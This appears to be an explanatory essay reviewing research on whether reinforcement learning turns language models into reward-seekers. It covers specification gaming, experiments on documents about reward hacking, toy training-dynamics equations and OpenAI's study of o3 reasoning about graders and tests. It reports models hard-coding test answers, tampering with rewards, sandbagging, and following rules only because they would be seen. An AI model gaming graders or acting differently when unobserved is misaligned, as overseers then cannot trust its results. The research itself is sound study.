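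The same post has a thought experiment in which aliens train a captive human to predict alien text, and operate on the captive's brain after each mistake. The captive doesn't care about the score. But if the aliens leave the answers in view, the captive may copy them to avoid surgery or to finish training sooner. An agent can pursue reward single-mindedly without valuing it for its own sake. The definition of reward-seeking that OpenAI uses covers such an agent, but Turner's word "intrinsically" excludes it.

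### Reward optimization and specification gaming

By 2025, language models were often caught cheating on tests, and people asked Turner whether this refuted the essay. Turner answered in December 2025 that it did not, because "reward hacking" covers two behaviours. In reward optimization, the AI tries to raise the numerical reward for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the reward function to always return the maximum. In specification gaming, the AI finds an unintended way to produce a higher-scoring output, such as hard-coding the answers that unit tests expect. Turner argues that nearly all observed reward hacking is specification gaming.

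Turner had drawn a similar distinction earlier, under the username TurnTrout, when commenting on an OpenAI paper about reward hacking. The paper compared reward hacking to what happened in Hanoi in 1902, when the government paid for rat tails and people began farming rats. Turner objected that the rat farmers already wanted money, whereas reward at first only updates an AI. The models in the paper were aiming to pass tests, but they didn't write that they wanted to pass in order to get high reward. That omission is only weak evidence that reward wasn't their goal. A mention of reward would also be weak evidence that it was, since a model may use the word to mean only doing well.

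The distinction is useful, but some cases are hard to classify. One reader of Turner's reassessment raised the case of an AI that was told to make a function run faster and overwrote the timer instead. Another reader classed the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera, which would make this specification gaming, though the AI did tamper with the measurement.

Turner's current terminology also doesn't match his own 2022 definition of a reward optimizer. Suppose the tests for the date function wrongly require it to accept 30 February. A model can then either accept the date and get reward, or do the task correctly and get none. A model that reliably took the rewarded option in cases like this would meet the 2022 definition, even though it never touched the reward signal and Turner would now call its behaviour specification gaming.

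### What Turner changed, and what would prove Turner wrong

Turner withdrew one argument, which was that reward-seeking could become a system's main goal only if it took hold early in training, and that a system wouldn't know about reward that early. The argument fits people, who value their friends long before they learn that the brain has a reward system, but language models already know what reward is when reinforcement learning begins.

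Turner now finds reward optimization more likely than in 2022, for three reasons. First, if thoughts about reward are present from the start, training can reinforce them. Second, models may have absorbed the stereotype that smart AIs seek reward, and may act it out once they see themselves as smart AIs. Third, models have turned out easier to steer than Turner expected, so a developer could probably make one prioritize reward just by telling it to. Only the first reason depends much on the training rule.

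Turner still predicts that reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a reward optimizer, and has described what would refute this. A published result would have to show that a trained system, given a choice between getting reward without completing the task and completing the task without reward, chooses the reward more than 70% of the time across diverse tasks. The behaviour would have to come from standard training, without instructions to maximize reward or finetuning on examples of doing so. The system would also have to act on the reward signal itself, by tampering with the reward function, changing stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

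A second prediction is about the cause. To refute it, someone would have to refute the first prediction and also do one of three things: replicate the result in a model that never read about AI, show that the result persists after removing the stereotype of the misbehaving AI, or show by credible analysis that the training dynamics alone produced it. These requirements separate the effect of the training rule from the effect of stories about AI in the pretraining text.

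Turner is still right that reinforcement learning does not make reward the trained system's goal by definition. Gwern argues that the outcome depends on the system and its environment, which is compatible with Turner's claim. Turner's related claim that reward functions don't represent goals is partly about how to think about them. Evan Hubinger pointed out in the comments that developers often do write a reward function to express what they want, but writing it doesn't give the model that goal.

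The claim that trained systems won't primarily optimize reward is a prediction that needs evidence. Turner cited an Anthropic experiment in which Claude almost never modified its own reward function, even after training that nudged it toward doing so. That experiment is evidence about tampering, and Turner acknowledged that there were no experimental data on models that choose actions because those actions earn reward but leave the reward signal alone. Højmark and colleagues have since provided some, finding that o3 checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader over users and developers as training went on. This weakens the case for expecting models to be indifferent to reward, but it can't settle Turner's bet, which requires a model to try to influence the reward signal, because these models did what they believed the grader wanted.

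## What does a pretrained model already know about rewards and graders?

Pretraining text contains many exams, marking schemes, software tests and discussions of reinforcement learning. Turner now accepts that this makes reward-seeking more likely. Training acts only on what the model samples, so the more often thoughts about reward occur at the start, the sooner training can reinforce them.

### How rare is too rare?

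Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe the growth of a trait with an equation from evolutionary biology. Give each rollout a score $s$, such as 1 if it mentions a grader and 0 if it doesn't. Let $\omega$ be the rollout's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average level $T$ of the trait then changes by

$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

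The covariance is positive if rollouts with the trait gain more probability than rollouts without it. This can happen even if the trait doesn't cause the reward, as long as it appears in the same rollouts as something that does. If no rollout shows the trait, the covariance is zero.

In one experiment, a small model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions after a user passed on somebody's suggested answer. The reward depended only on correctness. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests.

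A trait that helps a model earn reward can still be too rare for training to strengthen. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models from scratch on nine million text puzzles. In these puzzles, a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works, so after two failures with the key it is better to switch to the hammer. The researchers varied how often the training text showed this switch, then trained the models further with a form of GRPO.

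The best predictor of whether a run learned to switch was the expected number of groups in which at least one rollout switched and won. The chance of learning was 10% with about 10 such groups, 50% with 35 and 90% with 80. When the text showed the switch in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it. Training made switching rarer in those runs, because using the key again kept earning reward. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs at the 1-in-232 level learned to switch.

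These thresholds come from one puzzle world and models of at most 85 million parameters. If similar thresholds held for a run the size of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, a thought that occurred once in a million rollouts would probably be too rare, since it would appear only about five times. A thought that occurred once in 150,000 rollouts would appear about 35 times.

In most runs, the model learned to switch either for all nine tested obstacles or for none, which suggests that training reinforced a general habit of switching after failure. A habit of working out what the grader rewards could spread between tasks in the same way.

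### Documents about reward hacking

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports how often some real pretrained models reason about seeking reward. The researchers gave the models requests that left room for cutting corners, and a scratchpad that the models were told nobody would see. A classifier found reward-seeking reasoning in 0.1% of the scratchpads of a pretrained Haiku model, and in 0.5% for the largest model in another series. At a rate of 0.1%, 5.3 million rollouts would include 5,300 with such reasoning. The rate on ordinary tasks may well be lower, because some of the requests explained how the work would be evaluated.

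The main experiment tested whether training on documents about reward hacking changes these rates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote two sets of documents. In one set, Claude aims to maximise reward above all else and always reward hacks when it can. In the other, it puts the user's intent first and never reward hacks, and following that intent is the most efficient way to earn reward. Both sets discussed reward hacking at length without demonstrating it. The researchers continued training the pretrained models on either the first set (150 million tokens) or the second (92 million), making three passes through the documents.

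| Model and measure | Before | After "Claude hacks" documents | After "Claude never hacks" documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model, reward hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Largest model, reward-seeking reasoning | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku, reward hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Haiku, reward-seeking reasoning | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

Two smaller models each did not respond as expected to one of the sets of documents. The second set made the largest model reason about reward more often but reward hack less, probably because some of its documents presented serving the user as the way to get reward.

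Blatant cheating stayed rare. After a short stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of answers, the researchers showed the Haiku models flawed grading code. The model trained on documents saying that Claude hacks tried to overwrite the tests in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for a model trained on neither set of documents.

More realistic later training removed most of the effect. Hu and colleagues tried supervised training on example conversations and, separately, reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Both reduced test overwriting to about zero. They also nearly eliminated the increase in deception, except in one variant, where deceptive reasoning rose from 0.1% to 1.5%. Slight increases in ordinary reward hacking remained, some small enough to be noise. Reinforcement learning left more of the effect than supervised training did, which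 the researchers attribute to its reliance on the model's own samples.

A smaller experiment in the appendix is more relevant to outcome-based training. Supervised training first reduced reward-seeking reasoning to a low rate in all the models. The researchers then trained them by reinforcement learning with a grader that accepted both honest and hacking solutions. All the models hacked more, but those trained on documents describing Claude as hacking reasoned about reward much more often. The documents had left a tendency that was hard to see before reinforcement learning. They were unusually concentrated and came at the very end of pretraining, so ordinary web text could have a much weaker effect.

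### How much does reinforcement learning add?

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) studied what reinforcement learning amplifies by training models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch. The training text included worked mathematics solutions in recognisable formats, two in code and one in prose. They then trained the models with PPO on school-level word problems, rewarding only correct answers. The models converged on a single format, often within one pass over the problems, and most of the gain in accuracy came with that change.

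Models did not always converge on the format they used most at the start, so starting frequency isn't the only thing that matters. One small model began with 62% of its solutions in one code format and 28% in the other, and converged on the second. When the researchers doubled the amount of the first format in pretraining, the model started from a similar split but converged on the first format, even though it was less accurate, and overall accuracy fell. A billion-parameter model converged on prose, which had been its rarest format.

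Other papers test whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared base and trained models by whether at least one of $k$ attempts solved a problem. According to the summary in *Primitives and Paths* (2026), the trained models did better when $k$ was small, but their base models often caught up when $k$ was large. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a model got right only after training. The base model solved all of them within 64 attempts.

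Reinforcement learning can sometimes extend a model's abilities beyond what it learned in pretraining. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found gains that persisted even at 128 attempts per problem, provided pretraining had covered the task only lightly and the training problems were just beyond what the model could already do. *Where RL Breaks* (2026) still describes this claim as contested.

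That dispute matters less for reward-seeking than for mathematics. A pretrained model already has most of the ability it needs to guess what a grader will check, so training could make such guessing common just by amplifying that ability.

### When two strategies score equally well

A grader that checks only the result gives a bug fix the same reward whether the model made it to help the user or to pass the tests. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026), Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues prove that, in a simple model, training with such a grader favours whichever strategy was more common at the start.

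Suppose the model uses strategy $i$ with probability $w_i$, given by a softmax over adjustable parameters $\eta_i$. The strategy earns reward $r_i$ on average, and the average over all strategies is $\bar r$. Following the exact gradient gives

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

A strategy's parameter therefore rises faster if the strategy scores further above average, and also if the model uses it more. For two strategies $a$ and $b$ that both earn the highest reward $r^*$, subtracting one equation from the other gives

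$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{w_a}{w_b} = (w_a - w_b)\,(r^* - \bar r)$$

This is positive as long as $a$ is ahead and some other strategy earns less. Say 90% of rollouts fail, 6% succeed while aiming to help the user, and 4% succeed while aiming to satisfy the grader. By the time failures have fallen to 1%, the equations give about 91.5% for the first aim and 7.5% for the second. The ratio between them has grown from 3 to 2 to about 12 to 1, although both earn the same reward. If the starting shares had been swapped, aiming to satisfy the grader would have ended up with the same lead.

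Geodesic, a research group that studies how a model's starting point affects its later alignment, simulated several versions of this model in 2026. When strategies started exactly tied, different runs often settled on different ones, depending on what the first few batches happened to contain. The group also simulated aligned and misaligned motives that produced the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. The training curves looked the same whichever motive became dominant.

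In another version, the model could learn either an honest strategy that solved 80% of tasks or a hack that always worked. When both were equally likely at the start, it learned the hack. When the hack started out rare, the model learned the honest strategy first and switched to the hack only after much more training. In this setup, a good starting point can delay hacking but can't remove the incentive to hack.

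Barzdukas and colleagues built a language model that behaves roughly as if it had a separate parameter for each strategy, though real networks don't. They finetuned it to respond as "Alice" half the time and as "Bob" the other half. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. They then used reinforcement learning on A questions only, rewarding correct answers regardless of the name. After this training, the model responded as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions, which were the same questions with a different label. Training favored Alice because she answered A questions, and this also made the model refuse B questions.

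### Acting out the stereotype

Stories and essays about AI might supply a character of this kind. In March 2025, Turner raised the hypothesis in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* that writing about AI systems that misbehave may lead models to misbehave. Turner's worry about the stereotype of the reward-chasing AI is one case of this broader hypothesis.

Models can pick up behaviour from descriptions. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes an experiment in which researchers finetuned a model on statements that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent makes Pangolin. When a prompt told the model it was Latent's AI, it answered in German. Anthropic also reported that during training, a Claude 4 model sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's own published research,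 probably because its training data included transcripts from that research. But Turner told Transformer that self-fulfilling misalignment was still "pretty hypothetical". The predictions of misbehaviour may have been right, or researchers may be finding what they look for.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the broader hypothesis by pretraining four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters. The first was trained on ordinary text. For the second, they filtered out text about AI and about menacing non-human minds, which removed about 9% of the pretraining data. The third and fourth were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, which showed AIs behaving badly in the third model's data and well in the fourth's. They then asked each model, as an AI assistant, to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action.

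| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, topics covered by the invented documents | Misaligned choices, other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The filtering result is the best evidence here that ordinary writing about AI leads models to make more misaligned choices. Adding more bad examples had only a small effect, which didn't carry over to other topics. After further training on conversations and preferences, the model that had seen those examples made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model. The questions covered topics such as deception and avoiding shutdown, and Tice and colleagues didn't use outcome-based reinforcement learning, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about whether models pursue a grader's approval.

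The rival explanation is that training selects for thinking about graders because it raises scores. If the stereotype is the cause, reward-seeking should appear even where training never rewarded it. If selection is the cause, reward-seeking should grow during reinforcement learning, especially where the grader's criteria differ from the task. Turner's proposed test on a model that has never read about AI would also help distinguish the two explanations.

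Some evidence favours selection. The o3 checkpoints that Højmark and colleagues tested came from a single training run, so differences in pretraining can't explain why later checkpoints sided more with the grader. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the average rate of exploits on all but one of its evaluations. But neither result shows where the behaviour came from, and training could have amplified a stereotype. The appendix experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests that both causes can operate together. Hacking rose whichever documents the models had read, but reward-seeking reasoning depended heavily on those documents.

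A cleaner test would train the public filtered and unfiltered models from Tice and colleagues with the same reinforcement learning, using graders that sometimes reward the wrong thing. The training would need to run for a long time, because a filtered model might only take longer to become reward-seeking. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, more varied training can make up for a lower starting probability of reward-seeking. Filtering out AI text would also leave in exams and software tests, which may be enough to teach a model about graders.

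## When would training favour thinking about the grader over learning the task?

If a model sometimes thinks about graders, training will make it do so more often only if those thoughts tend to accompany higher scores. In the date example, guessing about the tests reminded the model of leap years, so it passed when it would otherwise have failed. But the model could also learn to always check for leap years, and then guessing about the tests would no longer raise its score. Whether training favours thinking about the grader therefore depends partly on how quickly the model learns the task without it, and on how well each kind of learning carries over to other tasks.

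### Selection by results

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, treats training as selection among cognitive patterns. A cognitive pattern is any computation inside a model that influences what the model does, and it gains influence if it leads to behaviour that training rewards. Motivations are patterns that favour actions the model believes will lead to a particular result. A motivation in this sense requires no feelings or grand plans, and even a tendency to close every bracket counts. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, recommends this vocabulary because it may match how training changes a model.

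The essay's example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a learned reward model. An agent that cares only about passing correct tests does well, but it would do better if it also passed the faulty ones and scored higher with the reward model. An agent could also aim at something that has no effect on training, such as a high number in a log file. Training doesn't strengthen this aim if the agent edits the log, because its reward stays the same. But if passing the tests is its best way to get a high number, training strengthens the aim just as it would strengthen a wish for reward.

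Many motives could therefore lead a model to the maximum score. It could pursue reward, pursue some long-term end and score well to keep its influence (which the essay calls scheming), or have a collection of narrow motives, each suited to some part of its training. Scores alone can't distinguish these motives, so the essay adds "implicit priors", which cover everything else that makes a motive more or less likely, including how often the model acts on it at the start of training.

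According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, reward-seeking is a natural candidate for what training would produce because it is a simple goal that needs no extra instrumental reasoning. A schemer, by contrast, has to work out why a high score serves its ends. A patchwork of habits needs even less reasoning than reward-seeking, because each habit leads straight from a situation to an action.

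The essay's main argument against the patchwork is that it does badly in new situations. Suppose training introduces a kind of task for which the model has no existing habit, but it can tell what would score well. The updates then strengthen whatever general motive led it to act on that knowledge. The essay compares this to pretraining, which strengthens general rules of language more than memorised passages because the rules help with more texts. It concedes that developers might use only a handful of reward functions, in which case one narrow motive for each would be enough.

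*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up post by the same author, says that the most important omission is the effect of a model's reflection on its motives.

### Two kinds of rollout

*Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, turns the contest between reward-seeking and narrow habits into equations. It sorts every rollout into one of two groups. In a reward-seeking rollout, the model reasons about how to get reward and acts on that reasoning. In every other rollout, it relies on what it has learned about the task. For environment $i$, meaning one family of tasks together with its grader, the average reward is

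$$J_i = p_i\,s_i + (1-p_i)\,\ell_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of rollouts that are reward-seeking, $s_i$ is their average reward, and $\ell_i$ is the average reward of the other rollouts, which *Physics of RL* calls the local skill. The skill gap, $s_i - \ell_i$, is positive if thinking about reward helps.

To keep the share and both skills between 0 and 1, the post makes each one a sigmoid of an adjustable number. Call these numbers $z$ for the share, $x$ for the reward-seeking skill and $y$ for the local skill. In a single environment, following the gradient of the average reward gives

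$$\frac{dz}{dt} = p(1-p)(s-\ell), \qquad \frac{dx}{dt} = \alpha_s\,p\,s(1-s), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = \alpha_\ell\,(1-p)\,\ell(1-\ell)$$

The constants $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_\ell$, the learnabilities, set how fast each skill improves. The factors $p$ and $1-p$ appear because a skill improves only in rollouts that use it. If one rollout in a thousand is reward-seeking, the local skill gets 999 times as much practice.

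The model could eventually get a perfect score through either reward-seeking or skill at the task itself. In a single environment, training can favour reward-seeking if it helps from the start and the task skill improves too slowly to catch up. Training can also favour reward-seeking when it has no initial advantage, if the reward-seeking skill improves much faster. One commenter thought the second case plausible, since thinking about reward might lead a model to try effective strategies even if it doesn't help at first. The commenter also thought it quite plausible that narrow motives would make the best strategies easier to find.

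With several environments, an update in one can change behaviour in another. The effects add up:

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \sum_j C_{ij}\,p_j(1-p_j)(s_j-\ell_j)$$

The number $C_{ij}$ is the transfer from environment $j$ to environment $i$. It is 1 within the same environment and usually smaller between different ones. Each skill has its own set of transfer numbers.

### A race with numbers

Suppose that reward-seeking rollouts succeed 80% of the time and other rollouts 60% (both figures are invented). At the start, 0.1% of rollouts are reward-seeking, the rate that Hu and colleagues measured in the scratchpads of a pretrained Haiku model.

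The calculation is quickest with the replicator equation from evolutionary biology, which the equations in *Physics of RL* resemble. It drops the factor $p(1-p)$ from the first equation above, so the log-odds of reward-seeking, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, grow at a rate equal to the skill gap, which here is 0.2 per unit of training time. If reward-seeking starts at 0.1% of rollouts, its log-odds start at about −6.9. It reaches half of all rollouts when its log-odds reach 0, which takes 6.9/0.2, or about 35 units.

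This assumes the model gets no better at the task in the meantime. Suppose instead the local success rate climbs steadily from 60% to 80% over the first 20 units. The skill gap then shrinks from 0.2 to zero and averages 0.1, so the log-odds rise by only 2. Reward-seeking stops growing at 0.7% of rollouts, because the model has learned the task by then.

The factor $p(1-p)$ makes rare habits grow far more slowly. With it, the log-odds initially grow by 0.0002 per unit, and reward-seeking needs about 5,100 units to reach half even if the skill gap never closes. The earlier softmax equation for competing strategies depends on frequency in the same way. Geodesic's post, *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, reports that luck also matters when batches are small. Some starting points that lead to honest behaviour on average still produced runs that sampled a hack early and then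 learned it.

The estimate of 35 units is therefore too low for a rare habit. The slower equation may overestimate the time, because real networks share parameters between related habits. For example, rewarding a model for asking what the user will check might also make it more likely to ask what a grader will check.

### More environments, same compute

Now keep the total number of rollouts fixed and divide them equally among several environments. Assume that the habit of reward-seeking transfers completely between environments, and that local skills don't transfer at all. The habit then grows with every rollout in any environment, while each local skill gets only its own environment's share of the practice. With four environments, each local skill takes 80 units to catch up instead of 20. Using the replicator equation and a total of 80 units of training, the results are:

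| Environments | Units until local skills catch up | Reward-seeking share after 80 units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 40 | 5% |
| 3 | 60 | 29% |
| 4 | 80 | 75% |
| 8 | 160 | 99% |

This is a small example of the diversity hypothesis. Training favours reward-seeking here because the model has less time to learn each task separately. The individual environments are unchanged, and reward-seeking helps no more in each of them than before.

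*Physics of RL* trains until the behaviour stops changing, rather than for a fixed amount of compute, so only relative learning speeds matter. Adding environments speeds up the learning of whatever transfers between them. In the post's basic example, reward-seeking helps from the start and transfers well, while local skills hardly transfer. The post looks for the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs, and the relation is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

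The post also simulates up to 10,000 environments that differ from one another, with transfer between them depending on how similar they are. The same pattern appears as long as reward-seeking helps on average and transfers at least as well as the local skills. The exact numbers of environments mean little, because the simulation rescales the distances between environments to bring the threshold into a convenient range.

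The result depends heavily on the choice of growth equation. If the factor $p(1-p)$ is restored to the worked example, reward-seeking needs about 500 environments to reach half of all rollouts, or about 5,000 if it starts at 0.01% instead of 0.1%. In the first case, it also needs far more training, about 10,000 units. In a run of only 80 units, it would stay close to 0.1% however many environments there were. Under these equations, a variety of environments favours a rare habit only if the run is long enough for the habit to spread.

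### General skills also transfer

The hypothesis holds only if reward-seeking transfers better than the skills it competes with. Some of those skills clearly transfer well. A commenter on *Physics of RL* gave arithmetic as an example, and another guessed that most of the abstract reasoning developers hope for is equally general. A model that learns to reread the request and run its own code before answering will do better on most programming tasks, whoever grades them.

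If local skills transferred completely in the worked example, training on four environments would leave reward-seeking at 0.7%, the same as training on one. If they transferred half as well as reward-seeking does, reward-seeking's share would not rise above about 5%, however many environments were added. The assumption about how well local skills transfer seems the most doubtful part of the argument for reasoning models, because developers train these models on varied tasks to give them general skills.

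Transfer can also be harmful. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as changing how often a model uses each of its strategies, and finds that it can improve performance on some tasks while suppressing strategies that other tasks need. Some of the $C_{ij}$ would then be negative. For example, a habit of guessing what unit tests check might hurt performance in an environment that penalises such guessing.

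Reward-seeking would raise a model's score most when graders differ and the model can usually tell what each one rewards. Ten thousand programming problems with the same kind of hidden tests give a model little reason to learn about graders in general, since a single habit of writing code that passes tests would work for all of them. If the graders varied but the model had no way to infer what each one rewards, guessing would not improve its score.

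### When the skill gap lasts

*Physics of RL* acknowledges that treating the two kinds of rollout as entirely separate is unrealistic. A model that guesses what the tests check must still write the function, so anything it learns about dates should help whether or not it thinks about the tests. The post suggests a better version in which skill transfers from local rollouts to reward-seeking ones but not back. The skill gap would then last longer, so training would more easily favour reward-seeking.

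If skills learned in rollouts that think about the grader carry over to those that don't, and vice versa, the reward gap between them shrinks to whatever thinking about the grader adds for a model that already knows the task. That could be close to nothing with a sound grader, but an advantage remains with a flawed one. In the earlier case, one programming problem in fifty has a faulty test, so always writing the correct program scores 98%. Task skill can't close that gap of 0.02 on new problems. Under the replicator equation, a gap of this size would still raise reward-seeking from 0.1% to half of all rollouts in about 345 units of time.

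A model could also close the gap without becoming a reward-seeker. The behavioural selection essay suggests that a model might keep the motives developers intend and add a few narrow ones for the cases where the reward is wrong. If the faulty tests all reject answers for the same reason, the model can learn to avoid whatever triggers the rejection and otherwise write correct programs. This becomes harder when the faults vary and each one is rare.

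### The cost of thinking about the grader

A commenter on *Physics of RL* wanted its model to include a penalty for using or learning a skill. If reward-seeking succeeds only because of the local skill underneath it, the extra reasoning incurs a penalty without any benefit, and training should simply improve the local skill. But the penalty could also favour reward-seeking if one general skill replaces many narrow ones that the language model would otherwise have to learn separately.

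The post sets aside penalties for long chains of thought. Suppose thinking about the grader lowers a rollout's average reward by 0.02, either through such a penalty or because long rollouts sometimes hit the length limit. That loss would exactly cancel the advantage from the faulty tests. In the single-environment race, reward-seeking would then decline once the gap fell below 0.02, instead of settling at 0.7%.

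The essay has a partial answer to this. A model that pursues reward could rely on fast habits in familiar situations and still act on that aim in unfamiliar ones. It would then think about reward only where doing so was likely to help. On familiar tasks, its rollouts would look the same as those of a model with only habits.

In the comments, the post's author explained that the equations are meant to distinguish taking actions that happen to earn high reward from thinking about the grading process and trying to score well. A reward-seeker in this sense might behave very badly outside training, or perfectly well if it considered what a good grader would reward in the new situation. Another commenter objected that this conflates two distinctions: whether a system plans ahead, and whether it treats the reward process as fixed or as something it can change. The equations don't represent the second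 distinction, so even if the diversity hypothesis is right, it doesn't predict that varied training will lead models to tamper with their reward.

### Measuring the pressures

Researchers have begun to replace invented numbers with measurements. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research present trait selection decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that more varied training, with compute held fixed, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

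The team verified the decomposition on several training pipelines and models, so researchers can now measure why a trait spreads, whereas earlier arguments relied mostly on intuition. The decomposition alone doesn't show how strongly variety would favour reward-seeking in a particular run, because that also depends on how much reward-seeking helps there and how well it transfers. Soubki and colleagues also tested their covariance equation, and its estimates closely followed the trait levels they sampled from language models during GRPO training. An equation of this kind describes an update once someone has measured the rollouts, but forecasting a whole run also requires assumptions about how skills improve and transfer.

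One experiment supports a related idea in a much simpler setting. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 small agents with PPO to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Most agents trained in two stages, with a different goal object in each. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first.

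When the two goals shared a feature, such as being red, agents valued that feature more than if it had appeared only in the second stage, and valued the second goal's other feature less than they would have without the overlap. Features from the first stage kept some of their value when the second stage no longer rewarded them. Brown and Young could predict much of this by updating a few hidden variables with a policy gradient. *Physics of RL* represents a language model in the same way.

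The result fits the idea that training favours whatever recurs across tasks. It also suggests that the order of training matters, because a model that already relies on one feature may be slow to learn to use another. But the agents could see an object's colour in every maze, whereas a language model has to infer what its grader rewards. The agents also had at most two stages of training, while a language model may be trained on hundreds of environments.

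Finished training runs of large models provide little evidence on this question. OpenAI's o3 sided more with its grader as training went on, but *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) found no such effect in the open model Olmo 3. The two models differ in too many ways to tell whether the variety of their training tasks contributed to the different results.

*Physics of RL* proposes building small test cases because it considers checking each assumption in existing runs hopeless. Researchers would choose environments in which thinking about reward helps, then finetune a model to do this often enough for training to reinforce it. They would train copies on single environments and measure whether larger skill gaps make reward-seeking spread faster, and whether it transfers better than the local skills. They would then train other copies on larger sets of environments. If the diversity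 hypothesis is right, reward-seeking should take over from lower starting rates as the number of environments grows. Testing the prediction about fixed compute as well would require giving every copy the same total number of rollouts.

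## How often do models think about their graders, in words or silently?

If thinking about graders helps a model score well, such thoughts should become more common during training. Developers have started looking for them in their own training runs. The chain of thought is the easiest place to look, but a model can also represent a grader without writing about it, and detecting this requires tools that read the network's internal activity.

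### What o3 wrote as its training went on

In the metagaming study that OpenAI published in March 2026, Schoen and Nitishinskaya followed o3 through a stretch of reinforcement learning meant only to make it more capable. The model had not yet had any safety training, and the stretch included no alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers want when it has some reason not to. The researchers ran checkpoints from this training on a set of alignment tests and on hard engineering problems that OpenAI uses to measure ability. A language model then judged which chains of thought contained metagaming.

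On the alignment tests, the share of attempts in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. This share stayed at zero on the engineering problems, so the model hadn't just started saying it everywhere. Metagaming as a whole increased on both sets of tasks, and OpenAI has also seen it increase in more recent training runs.

The reasoning was often hard to interpret. In one attempt at a test about falsifying logs, the model guessed that another language model would score how believable its answer was, or that the training environment would look for certain keywords. It called the same situation both an evaluation and a training environment. The researchers found it difficult to answer even simple questions, such as whether the model thought it was in training. Counting metagaming doesn't require answering such questions, which is one reason they don't count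 only evaluation awareness, a model's awareness that someone is testing it.

Early in the run, the model rarely used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". Later it used them more often, and more often to mean some source of oversight or feedback outside the scenario. The researchers noticed these terms only after a lot of manual reading, and a search for words like "grader" and "reward" would have missed them. In five of the alignment tests, the model also wrote "Redwood", apparently after Redwood Research, more often than "OpenAI". It seemed to use the name for almost anything to do with deception, evaluation or alignment.

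Some of this reasoning led to good behaviour. In one test, the instructions told the model not to use code for its intermediate calculations. The model considered whether anyone could tell if it did, concluded that they would see the code run, and decided to follow the instruction. A developer wouldn't welcome that reason, because a model that reasons this way might use the code when it concludes, rightly or wrongly, that no one is keeping a record.

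### Why the reasoning increased

In the log test, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so the rise doesn't seem to come from reasoning models' tendency to write more as training goes on. When the researchers asked checkpoints afterwards whether a transcript came from a test or from real use, later checkpoints did not do significantly better than earlier ones. OpenAI suggests that training made the model more inclined to think about tests, rather than better at spotting them. This fits the evidence that reinforcement learning often amplifies what a model could already do.

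The incentives in a test had a large effect on how much the model reasoned about being evaluated. One of the alignment tests checks for sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. The model learns that it is being evaluated and that scoring above a certain threshold on a set of questions will block its deployment. In a reversed version, scoring below the same threshold blocks deployment. Over the course of training, reasoning about being evaluated increased in the original version, by many different definitions of such reasoning, but did not increase in the reversed version.

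Both versions told the model equally plainly that it was being evaluated, but in only one did good answers block deployment, giving the model a reason to hold back. It then had to decide whether to answer well anyway, so what the people running the test wanted became relevant. In the other version, good answers also led to deployment, so the model had nothing to work out. The result is what one would expect if training favours thinking about graders when it could change the decision. But a careful person might also think harder about the odder of the two tests, so the result doesn't show that the model wanted to score well with anyone.

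The observed rate of successful reward hacking stayed very low across the training environments during this period. So if metagaming helped the model earn reward, it probably did so mostly in rollouts that solved the task legitimately, as the guess about 29 February did in the date example. Metagaming may also have spread because it tended to appear in the same rollouts as other useful reasoning.

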